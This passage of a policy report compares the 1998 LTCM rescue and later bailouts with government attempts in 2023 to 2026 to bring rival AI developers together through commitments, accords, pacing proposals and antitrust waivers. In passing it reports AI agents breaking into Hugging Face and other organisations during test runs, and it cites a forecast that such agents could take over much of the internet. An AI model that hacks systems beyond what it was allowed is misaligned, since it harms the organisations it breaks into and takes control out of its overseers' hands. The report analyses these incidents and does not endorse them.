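The two lower figures are consistent with what was left, and the highest may include borrowed money. Barchart also reported leverage of roughly four times the fund's capital, but that would imply around $100 billion of positions at the start of July, far more than the other reports suggest.

No authority seems to have taken part in the sale. Neither the Times account nor Morrow and Towfighi's *The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players* mentions an official role. The SEC subpoenaed the fund's banks, but reports of this appeared only in late August. According to The Standard's *US SEC subpoenas Wall Street lenders over Situational Awareness meltdown, source says* (2026), the SEC wanted to know about the timing of trades that set off the lenders' demands and about the fund's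 communications with those lenders. Officials may have followed events privately in July, but there is no sign that any of them called a meeting or looked for a buyer.

### Why one buyer was enough in 2026

Citadel managed about $71 billion, so the $16 billion portfolio was large for it but not overwhelming. Citadel could also value the portfolio in a single night, because most of it was publicly traded shares. LTCM's portfolio was about five times as large, and many of its trades were private contracts that were hard to value or transfer.

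Citadel could sell the shares quickly, too. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *美监管机构传唤华尔街大行* (2026), reported that by August Citadel had told its investors it had sold more than 80% of the portfolio's assets, in nearly 100 large trades worth over $4 billion. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since 80% of $16 billion is $12.8 billion. Bawa (2026), in *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*, wrote that Citadel had shed 80% of the risk, which fits the smaller sum more easily. Either way, most of the risk was gone within about three weeks, while the LTCM consortium needed 15 months to get its money out.

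It helped that the rest of the market was holding up. Chip shares had fallen more than 20% in July, but Morrow and Towfighi noted that the S&P 500 was within 3% of its record high. In September 1998, by contrast, investors were avoiding almost anything risky.

Citadel only had to expect a profit, which it would not have to share with competitors who had paid nothing. It did not need to believe that a collapse would endanger other firms. Shares bought at 10% below the market price return about 11% (10 ÷ 90) if the market price stays the same. Citadel's main fund had been roughly flat for July before the purchase and finished the month up 5.9%. *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), an award article in the trade publication Risk.net, confirms that Citadel unwound the positions at a profit.

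LTCM also nearly had a single buyer, but Buffett's offer would have put the partners out of their jobs, and they knew that the creditors were discussing another plan. Aschenbrenner sold shares, kept control of his fund and had no consortium to turn to. These differences probably made it easier for him to accept a painful price. Still, the outcome depended on Citadel taking the risk after others had refused. If it had declined too, the fund's lenders might have had to sell the shares themselves.

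### How the four cases compare

The table compares each case against six conditions that could help firms reach a joint decision. "No better option" means the people who had to agree could not expect a better solution if they refused.

| Condition | LTCM, 1998 | Lehman, 2008 | First Republic, 2023 | Situational Awareness, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed diagnosis | Mostly | No, solvency in dispute | Partly, panic but also a weak business | Yes, too much debt |
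| Bounded cost | $3.6 billion | Unclear, plus an open-ended guarantee | $30 billion for 120 days | Price of the shares |
| Healthy payers | Mostly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Few parties | 16 firms | 12 firms, a buyer and British authorities | 11 banks | One buyer |
| Deadline | Next day | Sunday night | A few days | About 30 hours |
| No better option | Yes, after Buffett's offer lapsed | Doubtful, many expected public money | No, the FDIC could step in | Yes, others had declined |
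| Result | Orderly sale | Bankruptcy | Failure within seven weeks | Fund survived |

Four selected cases cannot establish a rule. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and these cases cover at most four. Lehman lacked several of the conditions, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. Every case had a deadline, including the failures. First Republic met enough of the conditions for the banks to agree quickly, but it failed because their money did not address its losses.

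The cases are also famous, so anyone filling in the table already knows how they ended and could easily judge the firms asked to pay as healthier when the rescue worked. A fairer test would include every time officials considered calling firms together, even if they decided against it, and would judge the conditions from records made before anyone knew the result.

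## What has happened when AI developers were asked to act together?

Between July 2023 and November 2026, governments persuaded competing AI developers to sign at least four joint sets of promises. The companies mostly promised to test their models, publish some of the results and let outsiders examine them. Unlike the fourteen firms that rescued LTCM, the developers did not agree in any of the four to give up a definite amount of money or time together. Some developers have slowed down, probably to their own disadvantage, but each decided to do so alone.

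A company gives up little by making a promise if it would have done the same thing anyway, or if nobody could tell whether it had broken its word. It can give up more by sharing information, because it may have to admit a weakness to its rivals. It usually gives up the most by holding back a model, since competitors can use the time to catch up.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google's parent company. Eleven weeks later the White House announced voluntary commitments from those four companies and from Amazon, Inflection and Meta. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

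The companies promised to have internal and outside testers look for dangerous behavior before they released a new model. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. They would protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy. The commitments had no deadlines or penalties, and no agency was responsible for checking whether the companies kept them.

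*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored all 16 companies on what each had made public. The average company earned about half the available points, and OpenAI had the highest score at 83%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so some of those zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, but the public could not tell which.

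At a summit organized by Britain and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, made more demanding commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, setting out the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

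Each company promised costly restraint, but would decide for itself where the limit lay and whether it had reached it. Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, so about 40% of the signers had not even published one.

Companies could also rewrite their frameworks. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its own in 2025 so that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Such a clause makes a company's restraint depend on what its rivals do.

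### What developers tell one another

Five days after the White House announcement of July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most capable models. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders and some charitable donors started a fund for safety research with a little over $10 million.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, attempts to break into or manipulate AI systems, and model capabilities that could cause serious harm. The members exchange this information privately, so outsiders cannot judge how much each company shares or how quickly.

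AI developers were uneven in disclosing break-ins by their models in 2026. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On July 30 Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google waited until September 18 to report that its model had entered three companies' systems in May, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

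All four companies belong to the Forum. Anthropic probably searched its records because of what OpenAI had disclosed, which shows how useful such reports can be to competitors. If Google had told the other members in May, they might have looked two months sooner. Google may have told them privately, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### Emergency meetings in 2026

The best-documented emergency meeting over AI brought together banks, not AI developers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to about 40 companies.

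On April 7 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model. Bloomberg (*Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*, in The Straits Times) and Reuters (*Bessent, Powell warn CEOs of cyber risks posed by Anthropic's AI model*, in Business Standard) both relied on unnamed sources, and the Fed declined to comment. But the two reports agree on the date, place and purpose, so there is little reason to doubt that the meeting happened.

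The heads of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had both helped pay for the LTCM rescue, were among those invited. Most of the executives were already in Washington for other meetings, so the officials could gather them quickly. The officials wanted each bank to protect its own systems rather than make a joint decision with the others. Each bank had good reason to do that whether or not the others did.

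The Fed also knew less about this danger than the New York Fed knew about LTCM after visiting Greenwich. The Fed had no access to Mythos for at least three months after it warned the banks, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). Some of the banks were using that time to fix their own weaknesses.

In July, the European Central Bank ordered banks, including the European units of several American banks, to fix gaps in their defenses against AI-assisted attacks by October 31 (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). It did not need to persuade the banks because it supervises them, but neither it nor the Fed supervises AI developers.

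Vice President JD Vance came closer to what McDonough did in 1998. In April he held a conference call with Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* cites several media reports of the call and quotes Vance as saying, "We all need to work together on this." It mentions no resulting agreement. The administration reportedly asked Anthropic to stop giving more companies access to Mythos, but that was a request to one developer.

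After the Hugging Face break-in, the White House invited Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to a meeting on August 4. Meta confirmed its invitation, while the other names came from unnamed sources and press reports, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). The companies were sending staff rather than chief executives to discuss a June plan under which developers would voluntarily submit models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to ARY News' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026). Both articles appeared before the meeting, so they are not evidence that the companies agreed to anything.

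There is therefore no confirmed case in 2025 or 2026 in which a government called rival developers together in an emergency and they jointly agreed to make a sacrifice. Vance's call and the August meeting both brought rivals together over an urgent danger, but the evidence for the call comes from press reports, and the meeting seems to have been about a testing program that was already under way.

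### The White House accord and the Paris Call

Two public meetings that autumn did produce signed texts. On September 29 President Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. Six of them, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the previous ten weeks, four of the six companies had disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems.

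Each signer promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding." Nadella was at the White House but did not sign.

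The accord required little that was new for some of the signers. Amodei and Altman had already committed Anthropic and OpenAI to outside evaluators on September 12. The accord also did not limit how fast the companies could go. McDonough had wanted the firms to pay for the 1998 rescue, but Trump did not want the accord to slow the AI companies down. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that he told the audience "whoever wins super intelligence wins."

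French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, some by video, on November 9. The meeting followed talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian on June 17. It took nearly five months to get from those talks to a signed text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

The signers agreed to develop a common way to evaluate advanced models, publish non-sensitive results and strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways to shut the models down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French government's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

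Six countries signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but their countries were not among the six.

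| Joint text | Who convened | Companies signing | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | US government | 7, later 16 | None | Nobody officially; academics did later |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Britain and South Korea | 16, later 20 | February 2025, for publishing a framework | Nobody officially; METR counted the frameworks |
| White House accord, September 2026 | US government | 6 | None reported | An outside auditor at each company |
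| Paris Call, November 2026 | France | 10 | None | Independent experts, with no set procedure |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four. Google and Meta signed all but the Paris Call, and xAI signed the Seoul commitments and the White House accord. The 2026 promise of outside auditors improved on 2023, when the companies had agreed to outside testing of models but not to an audit of their own controls. An auditor can tell whether a company follows its procedures but cannot make it stop if those procedures are too weak.

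### The call to slow down

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow all of them together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. The letter did not yet call for a slowdown, and Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this made it easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

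On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which had sped up progress since the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident, because he thought a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

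He proposed three steps:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could verify its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support, partly because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) argued that Anthropic had volunteered to be watched but had made any real slowdown depend on others.

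The replies came quickly. Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-like access. Musk called Amodei "right," according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was also supportive. But neither Altman nor Musk offered to delay a model in these replies. Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook," according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

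The first step did lead to action. Anthropic gave METR staff employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Under these arrangements, the companies give up some secrecy and some control over what the public learns about them. The arrangements also make it possible to check later promises, including promises to slow down.

### Companies that slowed down alone

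Developers had already held models back several times in 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Rodriguez described what was probably the same pause, in which OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests. OpenAI later released the model, Astra, even though its testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns.

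These decisions were costly, but no competitor had agreed to match them, and outsiders could not tell when the next one would come. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. No particular incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

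Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described these measures as first steps toward rules he wanted Congress to impose on every leading developer, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

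Six weeks is a substantial part of a typical lead. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival, it was giving up almost half its lead.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but the rise is poor evidence about the cost of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that funds tracking the MSCI share indexes had to buy the stock by that day's close. Some investors had also known about the delay for weeks. The same article found that the filing Anthropic made with regulators on October 26, before it sold shares to the public, mentioned a recent decision to put off pretraining by more than a month.

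The article's main complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule or could tell when training really began. The October filing partly answers this, because a company that misleads investors in such a document risks lawsuits. The author also accepted that Anthropic had probably moved something. Evaluators with employee-like access could confirm the new start date, but they would find it harder to judge whether Anthropic would have started in November if it had not been worried about safety.

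The extra security and alignment work could make Anthropic's model safer. But the delay applies only to Anthropic, so it may do little to postpone the danger if a close rival keeps going.

A simple example shows how competition can shrink the effect of a delay. Suppose that Anthropic would develop a dangerous capability on day 400 and its closest rival on day 403. If Anthropic alone loses 42 days, it gets there on day 442, but the rival still gets there on day 403. The world gains three days:

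403 − 400 = 3 days

If the rival also waits 42 days, it gets there on day 445. Anthropic is then first, on day 442, and the world gains the full six weeks:

442 − 400 = 42 days

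## Could a government do the same with competing AI developers?

An American president or cabinet secretary could probably get the heads of the leading AI developers into one room within days. How much they would agree to depends on the request. Securing the models of a failing company would closely resemble the LTCM rescue. Sharing a warning or a fix would be easier, and getting them all to temporarily stop training new models would be much harder.

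People who argue about joint action on AI rarely bring up the LTCM rescue. Amodei modeled embedded evaluators on the supervisors who work inside large banks, and lawyers mostly compare AI safety work with the sharing of cybersecurity information. The comparison with LTCM is therefore largely inference, and no AI emergency has tested it.

### Securing a failing developer

If a developer had borrowed heavily to build data centers and could no longer pay its staff, the people who guard its model weights might start to leave within days. The weights would fit on a few hard drives. Rivals would have good reasons to pay for guards and engineers. A thief who got the weights could run a powerful model without the developer's safeguards, and a disaster caused by one company's model would probably bring strict new rules for all of them.

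The rivals would contribute money, which is easy to divide. If keeping the models secure for a year cost $2 billion, four companies could pay $500 million each, and they might recover part of it by selling the data centers. An official could invite them, refuse to add public money and let them set the terms, much as McDonough did.

AI developers would have less time to act than the banks had. LTCM became less dangerous with each position it sold, but a thief needs to copy a failing developer's model weights only once, and no later payment can undo that. The rivals might also want the failing company's models and researchers. They could learn a lot from a model they owned together, so the agreement would have to deny them access to it, or one company would have to buy it outright. One buyer was enough for Situational Awareness. But if one leading developer bought another, the industry would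 lose a competitor, and antitrust officials might object.

### Sharing a warning or a fix

Suppose a developer finds a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards on several companies' models. Telling the others takes a few hours and causes it some embarrassment, and each of them can test the claim the same day. Nobody has to divide a cost or wait for a minimum number of companies to join.

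Developers can do much of this without a government host. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. A government host could still include developers outside that group and pass on warnings without naming the sender. The main obstacle is that a warning may reveal to rivals what an unreleased model can do. It is also hard to notice when a company decides not to send a warning.

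### Pausing together

The table compares the three requests with the LTCM rescue. The entries for AI are judgments about cases that have not happened.

| Condition | LTCM, 1998 | Securing a failing developer | Sharing a warning | Pausing together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loss all parties share | Yes | Probably | Often | Disputed |
| A cost that divides equally | Yes, in money | Yes, in money | Little to divide | No |
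| An agreed diagnosis | Mostly | Likely if it runs out of money | Yes, if others can repeat the test | No |
| A deadline | Next day | Days | Hours or days | None without an accident |
| Few parties | 16 firms | One buyer or a few rivals | Any number can join | Every leading developer, including Chinese ones |
| A trusted host with continuing power | New York Fed | None obvious | Less necessary | None obvious |
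| A way to check performance | Firms could see the money arrive | Partly, since money is easy to check | Poor | Possible, but incomplete |

LTCM's creditors could see the fund losing money every day, but nobody can watch an AI disaster approach in the same way. Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet is a forecast, and Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX," according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A serious accident would probably narrow this disagreement and create a deadline, but a pause after that may come too late.

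The same pause would also cost some companies more than others. A developer that has just finished a large training run could spend a six-week pause testing the result. Another may be about to start a run. If its idle computers cost $50 million a day, the pause would cost it $2.1 billion (42 days × $50 million), plus any lost sales.

The larger contributors to the LTCM rescue made up the money that other firms refused to put in. An AI developer can't make up for a rival that keeps training by pausing for longer, because it would only fall further behind.

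Even the companies most in favor of slowing down might refuse to stop completely. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay in which the Anthropic Institute wrote that it expected Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But in November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, and that he wanted it to go more slowly. An official would therefore have to ask for something more specific than a pause, such as a limit on the computing power used for training or on the use of AI to improve AI.

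### What a company gains by refusing

A bank that stayed out of the 1998 rescue avoided putting in about $300 million but did not take customers from the firms that paid. A developer that keeps training while its rivals wait may take a large part of their market.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two equally strong developers expect to share $100 billion of future profits, and a pause costs each of them $2 billion. If one pauses while the other trains, the one that trains gets $80 billion of the profits and the other gets $20 billion. Unless both pause, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that costs each of them $60 billion, which is an expected loss of $6 billion each. The table shows what one company can expect to make:

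| | Rival pauses | Rival keeps training |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | $48 billion | $12 billion |
| Company keeps training | $74 billion | $44 billion |

Each company does better by training, whatever the other does. So both train and make $44 billion each, though each would have made $48 billion if both had paused. A company that breaks the agreement while the other pauses makes $74 billion. That is $26 billion more than it would make by pausing too, and more than six times the $4 billion it gains from a successful pause. In the earlier LTCM example, a firm could save $100 million by letting others pay, but the rescue was worth $200 million to it. The banks therefore had much less to gain by refusing, compared with what they stood to lose if the deal collapsed.

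Verification can change this result. If the company that pauses discovers within days that its rival is still training, it can start again before it loses much. Suppose the rival then gets $53 billion of the profits instead of $80 billion. After the expected loss from a disaster, the rival makes $47 billion, less than the $48 billion it would make by keeping its word. Each company should now pause if it expects the other to pause, and train if it expects the other to train. A meeting can then help by changing what the companies expect of each other.

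A penalty of more than $26 billion would also stop a company from cheating on a rival that pauses. If the company had only a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $52 billion.

Fear of a common disaster may not make a company pause unless it expects its rival to pause too. If the chance of a disaster rose to 60%, each company's expected loss would be $36 billion. If its rival paused, a company would make $44 billion by training and $48 billion by pausing, so it would pause too. But if it expected its rival to train, pausing would not prevent the disaster and would cost it $32 billion. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but Felstead noted that no developer paused, because none could be confident that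 the others would.

The example counts only profits. Executives may also care about their own lives and other people's, which would make them more willing to pause. But there are more than two leading developers, and any one of them could spoil the agreement.

Evaluators with employee-like access could probably see a large training run start inside the company where they work, but they would have more trouble detecting a secret run elsewhere. The companies would also first have to agree on which experiments count as training. The White House accord of September 2026 did not settle this, and it neither created a common auditor nor chose a single way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Rivals would also have to trust the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objected that METR, which has staff inside Anthropic, gets part of its funding from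 a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

### When US law condemns an agreement among rivals

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal "per se," whatever their benefits. Felstead thought a court might put a joint pause in this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

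He examined a plan by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. Everyone could resume once the danger was under control.

The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. If each decides alone whether to pause, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A contract to pause together carries the most risk. The companies could instead sign separate contracts with one auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considered this easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

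Notices, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies made an agreement. Companies that followed the most cautious legal advice would leave these out, and nobody could enforce their promises.

Safety may not be an adequate defense in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thought a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since a disaster would mostly hurt people who weren't the companies' customers. But a developer that lost could owe three times the damage it had caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

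An official's private encouragement would not protect AI developers from antitrust liability for a joint pause either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their joint program to buy surplus gasoline. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by government employees would not have given them immunity. McDonough could work informally without offering immunity because he was asking firms to invest in a fund together.

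Antitrust law is much less restrictive about warnings. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggested this as a useful model for sharing reports of flaws, incidents and defenses. The 2014 statement does not clearly cover talks about release dates, spending on training or how fast to develop models.

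### The waiver request and the lawsuit

AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing in September that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." He hoped the government would mediate the talks or at least make them possible. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin.

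The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Altman was probably right that companies can start sharing warnings and accepting evaluators without a waiver. But Amodei's plan also included limits on the rate of progress, which carry much greater legal risk.

Officials were reluctant to grant a waiver. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because the combination could protect them from challengers. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any leading developer with a concern could have a meeting. No company had requested a meeting as of September 17, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported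 that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* also described resistance from lawmakers and smaller technology companies.

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that subscribers would get less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. No ruling had been reported as of early December.

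The plaintiffs' public evidence is thin. They point to the July open letter and to the supportive replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted on the day of Amodei's essay. But the letter asked the government for help, and a company can publicly approve of an idea without promising its rivals anything. The plaintiffs would have a stronger case if private messages showed the companies agreeing on limits or dates. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, so Anthropic's later training delay would not by itself support their case.

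Even if it fails, the suit may discourage developers from cooperating. Their general counsels have to consider years of litigation, and notes from any meeting about pacing AI development could become evidence.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether such agreements needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against harm to competition, given the Supreme Court's decision about the engineers. The Chamber did not publish how many experts answered or who said what, so the answers don't show how common each view is among specialists.

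### Getting permission in advance

Companies have less guidance than they had a few years ago. aicentral explained in *The “Safety” Cartel* that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. In February 2026 they asked for comments on replacements, but they had not issued any by July. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, wanted the new guidelines to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and security. ICLE, a law and economics research center, proposed protecting research partnerships whose members together have up to 25% of a market. That might help smaller developers, but the leading companies' combined share would probably be far above the limit.

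Developers can already ask the Justice Department to review a plan, and the department replies in a business review letter that says whether it currently expects to sue. The department can change its mind, and the letter does not bind the states or private plaintiffs, though it may influence a judge. A reply usually takes months, but during the pandemic in 2020 the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent health-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, so they can move quickly. This route suits a system for sharing warnings, because the companies could describe it precisely before they need it.

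The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge such research by the rule of reason, and companies that register their project are liable for at most actual damages rather than triple damages. In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight considered this only partial protection for agreements to slow development. It noted that a court would view a promise to invest in safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

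Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president, or an agency acting on the president's behalf, arrange a voluntary agreement among companies when conditions may directly threaten national defense. Companies that follow the agreement can use it as a defense against antitrust suits. But the attorney general must approve the agreement and find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose, and federal officials monitor the companies' meetings.

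The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It held a public meeting on the plan on May 21 and published the final agreement on August 17, 88 days later, which is more than twice the six weeks by which Anthropic delayed its next model. The government could shorten the wait by negotiating a general agreement before an emergency and adding the details when one occurs. It is less clear whether a court would accept a joint pause under section 708, because officials have mainly used it to help companies produce or distribute more.

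Congress could solve the legal problem more completely. Felstead pointed out that if a law required every developer to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, complying would not be a conspiracy. The law would also cover companies that refused to attend a meeting. He thought Congress was unlikely to act soon, but he was writing in June, before the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's proposals for legislation.

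### Who could host the meeting?

The New York Fed dealt regularly with the firms it invited, and officials and industry sources told GAO that it had acted as an "honest broker." No American agency has the same combination of knowledge about AI developers, neutrality among them and continuing power over them.

The White House can get executives to attend, as it did for the accord. A president can also offer or withhold government contracts, control exports of AI chips and start a section 708 agreement. But Trump opposes a slowdown, so he would more plausibly host a meeting about securing a failing developer's models or sharing an urgent warning than one about slowing down. He has said he would appoint an "AI czar," and he considered a ten-member safety committee, according to Hindustan Times, but it is unclear what powers either would have.

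The Commerce Department's testing center, originally called the AI Safety Institute, knows the technology better. By July it had completed more than 40 evaluations of leading models, many before their release. Developers give it access voluntarily, so it could judge a claimed danger but could not make anyone act on it.

The Justice Department could advise the companies on what they may lawfully discuss, but it would be less suited to hosting their talks, because they might speak less freely in front of an agency that could later prosecute them. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of its antitrust division, said in April that his staff talked every day about information sharing and collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

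The Treasury and the Federal Reserve could help if a developer ran out of money, since they know its bankers and have experience with urgent meetings, but they have no special authority over model training. The best way to arrange a pause in training now would probably be for the White House to invite the developers to meet, with technical evidence from the Commerce Department and a section 708 agreement that the Justice Department had approved in advance.

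None of these hosts has much influence over developers in China. China Daily, a state newspaper, described Amodei's proposed coordination as a club that had written its membership rules before announcing its guest list. Chinese developers also have reason to distrust the plan, because Amodei wants the United States to keep its chip export controls while seeking cooperation on safety.

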